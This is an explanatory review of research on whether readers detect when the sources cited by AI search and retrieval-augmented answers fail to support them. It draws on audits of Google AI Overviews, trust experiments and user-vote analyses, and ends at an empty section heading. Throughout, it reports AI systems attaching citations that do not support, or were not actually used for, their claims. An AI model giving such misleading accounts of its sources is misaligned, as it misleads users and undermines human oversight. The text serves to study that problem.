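# Can people tell when an AI answer's sources do not support it?

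## How cited AI answers are made and what checking them involves

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and passes them, with the question, to a language model. The model then writes an answer, usually with links or numbered references. Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its results page), ChatGPT's web search and Perplexity all work roughly this way, as do many tools that companies use to answer questions from their own files. A reader who doubts a sentence can follow its reference and check the source.

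Researchers have used experiments, user votes and studies of professionals to examine whether readers notice when a cited page does not support the sentence that cites it. Their results are hard to compare because studies often do not distinguish between trusting an answer, noticing that a source does not support it, and noticing that the answer is wrong. These can happen separately. A reader can trust an answer without looking at its sources, or see that a source is useless and still correctly believe the answer. A reader can also find that every source supports the answer and still come away with a false belief.

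A source supports a claim when a careful reader could conclude from that source alone that the claim is true. The standard is demanding, but it does not require the claim to actually be true.

### The hope behind citations

Developers began training language models to cite sources partly to help the human raters whose judgments they use to improve the models. A rater often cannot tell whether a long answer on an unfamiliar subject is accurate. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and answer open-ended questions (*WebGPT*). They required the model to collect references as it browsed, so that raters could judge factual accuracy more easily than by researching each question from scratch. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained GopherCite to back its answers with verbatim quotations, so that a rater could compare a claim with a few lines of text. They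 cautioned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

In both projects, though, it was people's job to compare answers with evidence, and the system showed them the relevant passage. Someone reading an AI Overview has a different purpose and usually sees only a link.

### Where support gets lost

A RAG system begins by turning the user's question into one or more search queries. In many products, the model can also skip the search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, offered search tools with every request. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of its 380 requests, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2%. When gpt-5.4-mini did not search, it still gave substantive answers, which averaged more than 1,300 characters and had no citations to check.

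In the next step, retrieval, the search system ranks pages or passages by how well they match the query and passes the best matches to the model. A passage can rank first because it covers the right subject, yet contain nothing that answers the question. For example, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Malaysia's The Star, describes a query about when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's system answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with photographs but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

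The model then writes the answer using the retrieved passages and what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. It can misread a passage that contains the right answer. The Star also has an example of this. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees.

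Newer models still misread the sources they are given. In one test for *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six systems a fixed set of papers and asked how far earlier work had covered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims (68%) that a supplied paper was a near match for the question. The sample is small, and the interval around that percentage runs from 38% to 100%. Retrieval cannot explain the errors, because every system was given the papers.

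The last step is the citation itself, which a model may produce partly independently of the answer. This is troubling because a citation may then not mean that the model took the fact from the cited document, but the evidence is more speculative than for the earlier steps. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a distractor built on the same sentence pattern. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how much each swap changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. That tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences, although it should matter most if the citation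 followed from using the document. The study covered only one small model on single-fact questions, and large commercial systems may work differently.

van Dort and Heuss accordingly distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. A reader can check only for correctness. The list under an answer is also a poor record of what the system looked at: *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an analysis by Strauss and colleagues (2025) of roughly 14,000 search conversations, in which the pages that models apparently visited and the pages they cited differed substantially, by an amount that varied with the model.

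A citation can also point to the wrong document. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, citing one source per sentence. An automated judge, which the team compared with human assessors, classified 107 of the larger model's 572 citations and 93 of the smaller model's 301 as not supporting the text. In the team's example, a correct fact is followed by the wrong citation number, so a diligent reader who follows the link finds conflicting information and may doubt something true.

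### One claim, four sources

An invented example shows the different ways a citation can fail. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The Lindow ferry carries bicycles free of charge" and cites four sources. The first, the ferry operator's fare page, supports the claim with the line "Bicycles: no charge". The second, a history of the ferry, does not mention bicycles. It is an irrelevant source because it neither supports nor contradicts the claim, even though it is about the same ferry. The third, a local newspaper article, contradicts the claim by reporting that the operator began to charge three euros per bicycle last month. The fourth, a link labelled "Passenger guide", opens an error page. This is an invalid citation, a category that also includes made-up links and links to a page other than the one named.

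If the newspaper is right, the fare page is out of date and the sentence it supports is false. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The fare page exists and supports the sentence, but if it is out of date, it is not adequate.

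Support and truth therefore vary independently, and all four combinations occur:

| | The cited source supports the answer | The cited source does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Bicycles travel free, and the link opens a current fare page that lists them as free. | Bicycles travel free, but the link opens a history of the ferry. |
| **The answer is wrong** | The operator now charges, and the link opens an old fare page that still lists bicycles as free. | The operator now charges, and the link opens its official price list, which shows the charge. |

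The bottom right cell is the Yo-Yo Ma case, where the link looks excellent but the page does not support the claim. For the bottom left, The Star describes a test by the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain. He published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and put himself at the top. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win, which the post fully supported.

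AI answers are often right even though their sources don't support every claim. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports results from Oumi, a company that sells claim-checking technology. Among 1,609 AI Overviews on factual questions from early 2026, 39% were right and had support for every claim, 52% were right but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. In the wrong overviews, the cited text supported about half of the individual claims, so a reader who checked one claim at random had roughly an even chance of finding it supported.

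Those figures probably make the sources look somewhat worse than they are. An overview counted as right if it answered the question correctly, so the unsupported claim may be a side remark. Oumi checked each claim against only the text fragment that Google had linked, and the rest of the page might have supported it. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Webb also compared two generations of Google's model on 158 questions. Overviews became right more often, but the share that were right and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

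Wrong answers usually come with sources too. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 factual questions three times each to three commercial RAG products, all working from the same documents. Leaving aside questions that the documents could not answer, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with sources, and Google's gave 70, all with sources. OpenAI's product returned no comparable data. Here, "with sources" means only that retrieval returned something, and Google's product attached retrieved text to practically every request, whether its answer was right or wrong. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about whether an answer is right from the presence of sources.

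In the same study, the document collection turned out not to contain the answers to 18 questions. Google's product still answered in 53 of 54 trials on those questions, and 33 of its answers were correct despite having no support in the documents, presumably because they came from what the model had learned in training.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the tested products. They disclose this and have released their logs. Their product had the lowest headline score of the three products. The conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the product ranking than for the figure for wrong answers, which does not benefit their employer.

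### How often citations fail

In published studies, between about a tenth and about half of statements have citations that don't support them, and much of the variation comes from how researchers count.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, the audit that later work cites most often, in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Nature Communications). They put 800 medical questions to seven models, all now well out of date, and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Independent assessments by doctors agreed with the automated results.

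Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found a much lower rate. They split AI Overviews on trending searches from March and April 2026 into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the text of the pages that the overview cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In all, 7.0% of claims were absent from the pages, as when an overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that no cited page mentioned. The pages contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the source described a loop around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources conflicted with each other. A claim counted as supported if any of the cited pages supported it, so the test was more lenient than a reader's check of a single link.

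The results of the newest audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), are far less comforting. The researchers sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. Their automated checker found support in the cited pages for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. Human coders were more lenient, so the researchers corrected for the checker's errors and estimated the share at 56.7%, with an interval from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

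Two audits of the same product in the same year found rates of 11% and 43%, partly because they used different questions. Half of the searches in the spring audit were about sport, while the health questions were long and often complicated. The audits also used different checkers, which may matter as much. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five automated checkers over identical answers from AI research assistants and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers largely agreed about which citations were fine but disagreed about which to flag. An unsupported rate therefore means little unless the report names the checker that produced it. Even the low estimates imply that anyone who regularly opens the sources of AI answers will find unsupported claims.

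Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether better-supported answers were more accurate. They had a model grade each overview against criteria written by physicians, and the correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. The researchers suggest that the web pages may be outdated or at odds with medical consensus, that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Under any of them, a reader who checks whether sources support such an answer learns less about its accuracy than the designers of cited answers hoped.

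### What a check consists of

Checking means opening or inspecting a cited source, whatever the reader concludes from it. To protect against an unsupported claim, a reader has to decide to look, open the source, judge whether it supports the claim, and act on that judgment.

Readers must first decide to check the sources, and the number of citations discourages them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited 2,848 answers from four AI search engines and found that 91.2% had citations in the text, with an average of nine in each of those answers. Few readers will open nine pages for one answer, so most have to choose which to check, and nothing about the links shows which sources fail to support the answer.

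Readers can discover a broken link, such as the one to the ferry's passenger guide, by opening it. The ferry's history page is harder to recognise as irrelevant because it loads properly and has the right name at the top. The reader has to search it for a statement about bicycles, and confirming that there isn't one takes longer than finding one would. A contradiction can be easier to see once the reader reaches the right paragraph. But a reader who happens to open the fare page first will find support there and stop before seeing the contradiction in the newspaper article.

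Acting is a separate step because a person can judge a source useless and still keep the answer. This is sometimes sensible, because many right answers have poor sources. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. They describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system. They add that an overseer needs the means to intervene as well as the understanding to see when to do so.

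The share of faulty citations that readers stop is the product of the rates at the four steps. As an invented example, suppose readers decide to look at 20% of faulty citations, succeed in opening 90% of those, judge 70% of what they open correctly and act on 80% of their correct judgments. They would stop about 10% of the faults (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). Raising the rate of correct judgment from 70% to 100% would increase that to only about 14%, while doubling the share of citations that readers decide to look at would increase it to about 20%. An experiment that requires participants to inspect every source can therefore provide good evidence about their judgment but very little about how many faults ordinary readers catch.

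### Measuring whether a reviewer catches faults

Counting the faults a reviewer catches is not enough to measure how well they can tell when sources don't support an answer, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every fault. Researchers usually address this with signal detection theory, a set of tools from the psychology of perception for separating how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them.

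Suppose three reviewers each examine 20 citations, ten faulty and ten sound. Anna flags eight of the faulty citations and five of the sound ones as faulty. Ben flags five faulty citations and two sound ones, and Carla flags eight faulty citations and two sound ones. The detection rate is the share of faulty citations that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound citations that a reviewer flags.

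| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

On detection alone, Anna looks better than Ben and as good as Carla. The theory gives a different picture. It assumes that each citation produces some impression of doubt in the reviewer, that faulty citations produce more doubt on average, that the two sets of impressions follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

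d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The threshold is how much doubt a reviewer needs before flagging a citation. It is measured by c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Anna and Ben tell faulty citations from sound ones equally well, but Anna needs less doubt before flagging one. Carla is better than both of them at telling faulty citations from sound ones.

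Whether Anna's readiness to object helps depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Given 100 citations, ten of which are faulty, Anna would flag eight faulty ones and 45 sound ones, and whoever has to follow up those 53 flags may soon stop taking them seriously. Ben would raise only 23 flags but miss half of the faults. A reviewer who flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 citations while catching no faults, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of checking.

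Goo and colleagues compared automated checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. The most lenient checker flagged 54% of the unsupported pairs and 10% of the supported ones. The strictest flagged 97% of the unsupported pairs and 75% of the supported ones. Yet the two were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported pairs, scoring 0.88 and 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed mainly in their threshold for flagging a pair, and most of the rise in the reported unsupported rate came from strict checkers rejecting citations that were supported.

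Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight should be studied in these terms. Laws and guidelines, including the EU AI Act, call for effective oversight of high-risk systems. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces risk, which requires overseers to reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They conclude that researchers should study which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity, and which affect response bias (here called the threshold). The distinction matters in practice because a warning label that only makes reviewers more suspicious will raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and an evaluation that counts only caught errors will make the label look successful.

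Their argument is conceptual and depends on someone being able to say which items are faulty. They acknowledge that identifying unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Citations pose a milder version of this problem. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even when the source backed it only in broader terms. This applied to 4.4% of their claims, all of which a stricter reader could reasonably have flagged.

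The approach works in practice with people who check AI output. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they detected errors.

Studies of cited answers do not always allow this kind of analysis. If every citation that participants see is faulty, the experiment can measure a detection rate but not a false alarm rate, which is how often participants reject sound citations. It therefore cannot distinguish a participant who has become better at judging sources from one who has become more likely to reject any source. The definition of a fault matters just as much. A reviewer may be good at detecting unsupported citations but unable to detect wrong answers, and in the health overviews that Agnoli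 and colleagues audited, skill at detecting unsupported citations would have been almost no help in detecting wrong answers.

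## Two experiments with random and invalid citations

In March 2024, two American research teams separately tested whether people trust an AI answer more when it has citations, and whether bad citations raise trust as much as good ones. Both found that citations raise trust slightly. In one experiment, participants trusted answers with bad citations less than answers with good ones, while in the other, bad citations made no measurable difference. Neither team asked participants to judge whether a source supported the answer, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether people notice bad sources.

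### Random links under answers to people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a search box. GPT-4 answered them, and the study's website cut every answer to at most three sentences. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

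The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 110 got what the researchers called valid ones and 87 got random ones. To find valid citations, the system used GPT-4's finished answer as a Google search query and cited the top result or the top five. The random citations were results the system had found for other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about sales software. Both kinds appeared only as numbers after the answer, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see its web address.

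Participants gave answers without citations an average rating of 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Answers with citations were rated about 0.4 points higher than answers without them, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). For comparison, participants rated answers to factual questions 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to earn more trust than one. They suggest that a single well-chosen citation may be enough to confirm an answer, but participants rarely looked at the citations, so most could not have known whether the citation was well chosen.

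The label "valid" may not be accurate for the search results, because the researchers never tested whether those pages supported the answers. The top result may be irrelevant, as the history of the Lindow ferry was. GPT-4 also wrote the answers before the search began, so none of the citations could be faithful in van Dort and Heuss's sense. The experiment therefore compares links that were probably on the right subject with links that almost certainly were not. The researchers didn't grade the answers either, so a participant who trusted an answer with random links may have been right to do so.

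### Whether random citations beat no citations

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite the experiment to support the claim that a citation can raise trust even when its source is irrelevant.

The results in the body of the paper are weaker than that. Ding and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rating when the others are held constant. Having citations added 0.39 points, and having random ones subtracted 0.27. On the simplest reading, answers with random citations were rated about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The researchers do not report a test of whether that difference is distinguishable from zero. If valid and random citations differed by as much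 as the regression indicates, the group averages imply a larger gap of about 0.26 points. The discrepancy may come from the demographic controls, or from how the researchers coded the random-citation variable for people who saw no citations.

The paper makes one direct comparison of random citations with none, but it covers only the answers whose random citations participants had inspected. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). This is a poor test of the abstract's statement because it leaves out the great majority of answers with random citations, which nobody inspected, and keeps those where something had made the participant look.

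The experiment shows that citations in general raised trust, and it suggests that random ones raised it less than valid ones. Estimated trust was higher with random citations than with none, but the experiment does not establish that random citations raise trust. Ding and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could test this difference.

That test would also need to fix a problem in the original analysis. The experiment produced 3,040 ratings, about ten from each participant, and the researchers' published commands treat every rating as independent. But some people give high ratings to everything, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten ratings from ten people. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the margins of error would almost double. The overall gain from citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for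 random citations would not.

Another reason to doubt the penalty is that participants inspected citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%). On the rest, they had no way of telling random citations from valid ones. Participants would have had to rate the inspected answers about 2.7 points lower than they otherwise would have for those answers alone to create an average penalty of 0.27 points. Inspected answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers as a whole.

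Ding and colleagues expected participants who had seen a random link to trust what followed less. They compared each participant's ratings on the three questions before and after an inspection and found that trust did not fall.

Participants with random citations inspected them less often than participants with valid ones, which is also odd because the citation numbers looked identical until someone pointed at them. Perhaps people stopped checking after finding the first links useless. But the two groups, of 87 and 110 people, may have differed by chance, and the same chance difference could explain the gap in trust.

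### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 participants recruited to resemble the US adult population, though few were over 65. Participants read answers to nine set queries, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and how often adults need vaccines. The answers were unaltered text from Google's AI Overviews, which was still experimental at the time.

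One group of 814 people saw the answers with the references removed, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable references. Four further groups saw other designs, such as colour-coded uncertainty. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, each on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

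To test the effect of bad references, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, replacing one reference in each. The new link was broken in five answers and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the reference group saw the altered version of three of the seven answers, chosen at random, and the original version of the other four. Li and Aral could then compare each person's trust in altered and original answers.

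They didn't change the remaining two answers because Google's own text already had faults. The answer on government policies to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. The answer on vaccines gave a recommendation for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Altogether, each participant in the reference group saw a faulty reference on five of the nine answers.

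The table shows how much each difference changed the ratings, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References rather than none | +0.091 (0.020) | +0.121 (0.029) |
| One faulty reference rather than all valid | −0.021 (0.014) | −0.008 (0.026) |
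| Broken links only | −0.021 (0.017) | −0.024 (0.029) |
| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 (0.066) | +0.042 (0.089) |

References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and under half the size of the effect Ding and colleagues found. The estimates in the top row look more certain than they are, because this analysis again does not account for repeated ratings by the same person. Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to check how often chance alone produced a gap this large. It did in 3.0% of the shuffles for trust and 4.4% for willingness to share. The effect is probably real, but it is small, and these percentages are not far below the conventional 5% limit.

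A faulty reference made almost no difference. Even at the low end of the uncertainty range, around −0.05, it would have cancelled only about half of the gain from having references. But that result comes mostly from the broken links. For irrelevant links, the estimate rests on two queries and could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to +0.12, a range wider than the whole benefit of having references. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one broken link makes little difference, but rather poor evidence about irrelevant sources. This is unfortunate, because irrelevant sources are harder to recognise than broken links.

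Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. They did not directly compare answers with a faulty reference to answers with none, but the conclusion is better supported here than in the other experiment. The gain in trust appeared in a group that saw faulty references on more than half of its answers, and the researchers could not detect lower trust in the altered answers than in the intact ones. However, the altered answers kept their other references, which qualifies the conclusion.

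References significantly raised trust on only three topics: inflation, jobs and AI, and civilian oversight of the police. The inflation answer was partly wrong and cited an article on the opposite problem, yet people trusted it more because of its references. This is the closest example in either experiment of citations making a wrong answer more believable, but it is only one topic out of nine.

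References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one, more among people outside the technology industry than inside it, and more among Democrats than Republicans. How often people used generative AI made no significant difference, although in their discussion Li and Aral list people with less AI experience among the more vulnerable. They found no clear pattern by age, gender or ethnicity.

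In the same experiment, people without degrees, people outside technology and Democrats also trusted AI answers less in general, so references may have brought sceptical groups closer to everyone else. The subgroup estimates also combine valid and faulty references, so they show who responds to references but not who fails to spot bad ones.

### Why bad citations cost trust in only one experiment

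Several design differences should have made bad citations easier to catch in Ding and colleagues' experiment than in Li and Aral's. Participants in the Ding experiment saw ten answers, and every link under them was random. Li and Aral replaced only one reference, so a reader could open another link, find a sensible page and never open the faulty one. In the Ding experiment, pointing at a citation number revealed the unrelated web address, while a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it. People may also know more about questions they chose themselves, as in the Ding experiment, than about tax policy or police oversight.

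These differences matter only if people look at the citations, and most participants did not. The penalty in the first experiment was weak. Given how few answers participants inspected and how the researchers calculated the margins of error, chance explains the different results at least as well as any difference in design. Li and Aral's estimate is more precise and is close to zero, so the experiments may not conflict.

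Li and Aral did not count clicks on links separately from other clicks, most of which participants needed to fill in the ratings. The group with references made 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer than the group without them. If all the extra clicks were on links, participants opened about one link for every three answers and left most of the faulty links unopened.

Li and Aral looked for signs that participants had noticed the faulty references. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, so the researchers reasoned that a faulty reference was most likely to be noticed there. But people whose first answer contained one trusted it about as much as people whose first answer did not (a difference of −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.09), and their trust in the later answers did not differ significantly either. A faulty link also did not significantly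 change how long people stayed on a page. However, nobody asked participants whether they had seen anything wrong, so someone could have opened a dead link, recognised it as dead and kept the same opinion of the answer. Participants had also learned at the start that they might see fictitious information, which may have made some of them less surprised by a bad link.

*Reference blindness* (2011), an older and much smaller experiment, tested whether readers notice irrelevant references. Researchers replaced the references in Wikipedia articles with unrelated ones and asked 23 college students to evaluate the articles' credibility. Only six noticed the replacement, although 17 said they considered references an important sign of credibility. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the study distinguishes noticing bad references from trusting the article, which the later experiments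 do not.

*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* describes prominence–interpretation theory, which may help explain this. Under the theory, an element of a page can affect credibility only if the reader first notices it and then evaluates it. Readers of a cited answer may notice the references and take their presence as a good sign without evaluating the cited pages.

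People can react differently when the evidence is easier to reach. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments on chatbots that analyse data, with citations that open a floating window showing the steps and results of the analysis. With these citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did without any explanation. Each citation leads straight to the calculation behind one claim, so checking it takes far less work than searching a web page for a sentence. The result suggests that citations don't necessarily raise trust in correct and incorrect claims alike, although the task was very different from reading a search answer.

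### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues based their experiment on an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". On this view, trusting someone partly means not watching them, so the less a person monitors, the more trust they show. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch and ask questions.

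In this theory, citations give the reader a way to monitor the AI, and the researchers argue that this option can increase trust even if the reader never uses it. Similarly, a mechanic who offers to let customers watch seems more honest, so most customers will see no need to watch. Ding and colleagues also draw on social proof, a term from psychology for the tendency to accept something because others appear to endorse it. A citation looks like an endorsement by whoever published the page. The theory therefore predicts that citations will raise trust and that the people who check them will be those with less trust.

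In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. The participants' behaviour fits the first prediction. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to them without making them feel a need to check. When they did check facts, they often turned to the same sources that Copilot had used.

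If well-researched answers had citations and guesses did not, it would be reasonable to use the presence of citations as a quick way to judge which answers to trust. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, created roughly this situation. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair again with truthful explanations, such as a list of supporting passages under the better answer and a notice under the worse one that its origin could not be traced. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before the explanations and 165 of 300 after.

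The improvement is large, but the notices caused some of it, and only 21 people took part, six of whom supplied 60% of the data. Participants also tended to dismiss sources on subjective questions, for which one wrote that sources "are not needed". This may be relevant to the policy debates that Li and Aral used.

Unlike in Łajewska and Balog's test, the commercial products in Do Rosario and colleagues' logs nearly always gave sources for their wrong answers too.

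### Whether checking lowers trust or distrust leads to checking

Ding and colleagues also predicted that trust would be lower when participants checked the citations, and it was. This result is only a correlation, though the abstract's phrase "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations" sounds as if checking caused the decrease. Their regression instead used trust to predict checking. They did not randomly assign anyone to check citations, and they recorded only one trust rating per answer, with none from before the participant looked.

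The same correlation could arise in at least three ways. Participants might inspect a citation because they doubt the answer, as the theory of monitoring predicts. They might instead inspect it out of curiosity, see an unrelated web address and lose trust. Or something else might cause both. A vague answer might lower trust and send people to the source, and some people may be sceptical and inquisitive about everything. Men, liberals and people in cities inspected citations more often than others, so inspection depended partly on personal differences.

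If bad links destroyed trust, people who inspected citations should have rated answers much lower when the citations were random than when they were valid. Ding and colleagues do not report the average rating for inspected answers with valid citations, so we cannot test this. Trust did not drop later, after people had inspected a random link, which gives a little support to the view that they doubted the answers before inspecting the citations.

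Inspection is a loose measure because it only meant hovering over a citation number, which can happen by accident. Of the participants with five citations, 58% inspected at least one, compared with 25% of those with a single citation. Five citations give people more to be curious about, but also more numbers to hover over by accident. People can also hover over a citation without opening it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots and found that the students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them.

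Other studies suggest that distrust can lead people to check the evidence, and that checking can also lower their trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, and those who used the evidence more tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another said they trusted the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence. Some people also appear to trust or distrust chatbots in general. When asked about their decisions in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 19 of about 200 participants volunteered that they trust chatbots by default and 31 that they distrust them.

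Li and Aral found that participants who trusted an answer more spent slightly less time on it, about one second less for each additional point of trust, as the theory would predict. But adding references increased both trust and the time people spent. Less monitoring may be a sign that an individual reader trusts an answer, yet a design change can increase both trust and time by giving people something new to look at.

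To find out how checking sources affects trust, researchers need to vary how much people check. Sohn and colleagues tried this with six participants, who answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot began its answer by expressing doubt, and 30% of the time when it didn't. When they had opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of answers whose source was plainly unrelated.

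Taken at face value, these figures mean that people find an answer less credible once they open its bad sources. But six people are very few, and the totals are hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants did not open the source, they accepted practically every answer with an unrelated source but only about six in ten of those with a matching one. Without opening the source, participants had little basis for treating the two differently.

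## What users' votes between cited answers reveal

The trust experiments asked people to rate one answer at a time. Several public websites show users two answers to the same question and ask which is better, and have collected tens of thousands of votes. Users of Search Arena, a site for AI search systems, tended to prefer answers with a larger number of irrelevant citations, almost as strongly as they preferred answers with more supporting ones. But on SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, voters were less likely to choose an answer if its citations did not support it.

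A vote records a preference, which is not the same as trust and says even less about whether the voter noticed a fault.

### From votes to coefficients

On Search Arena, users type a question and two anonymous AI search systems answer it side by side, with clickable citations. Users can vote at any point for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups, and the rest were requests for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

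To find out what voters favoured, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. Researchers can then add the differences between the two answers on features such as length:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

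Each x is answer A's value on one feature minus answer B's, and the coefficient γ is the weight of that feature estimated from the votes. Researchers usually scale the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Length had a coefficient of 0.334 on Search Arena. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched and one is a unit longer, the longer answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 58%. The same difference in length would raise an 80% chance only to about 85%. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so a one-unit lead in citations would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

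### Supporting and irrelevant citations on Search Arena

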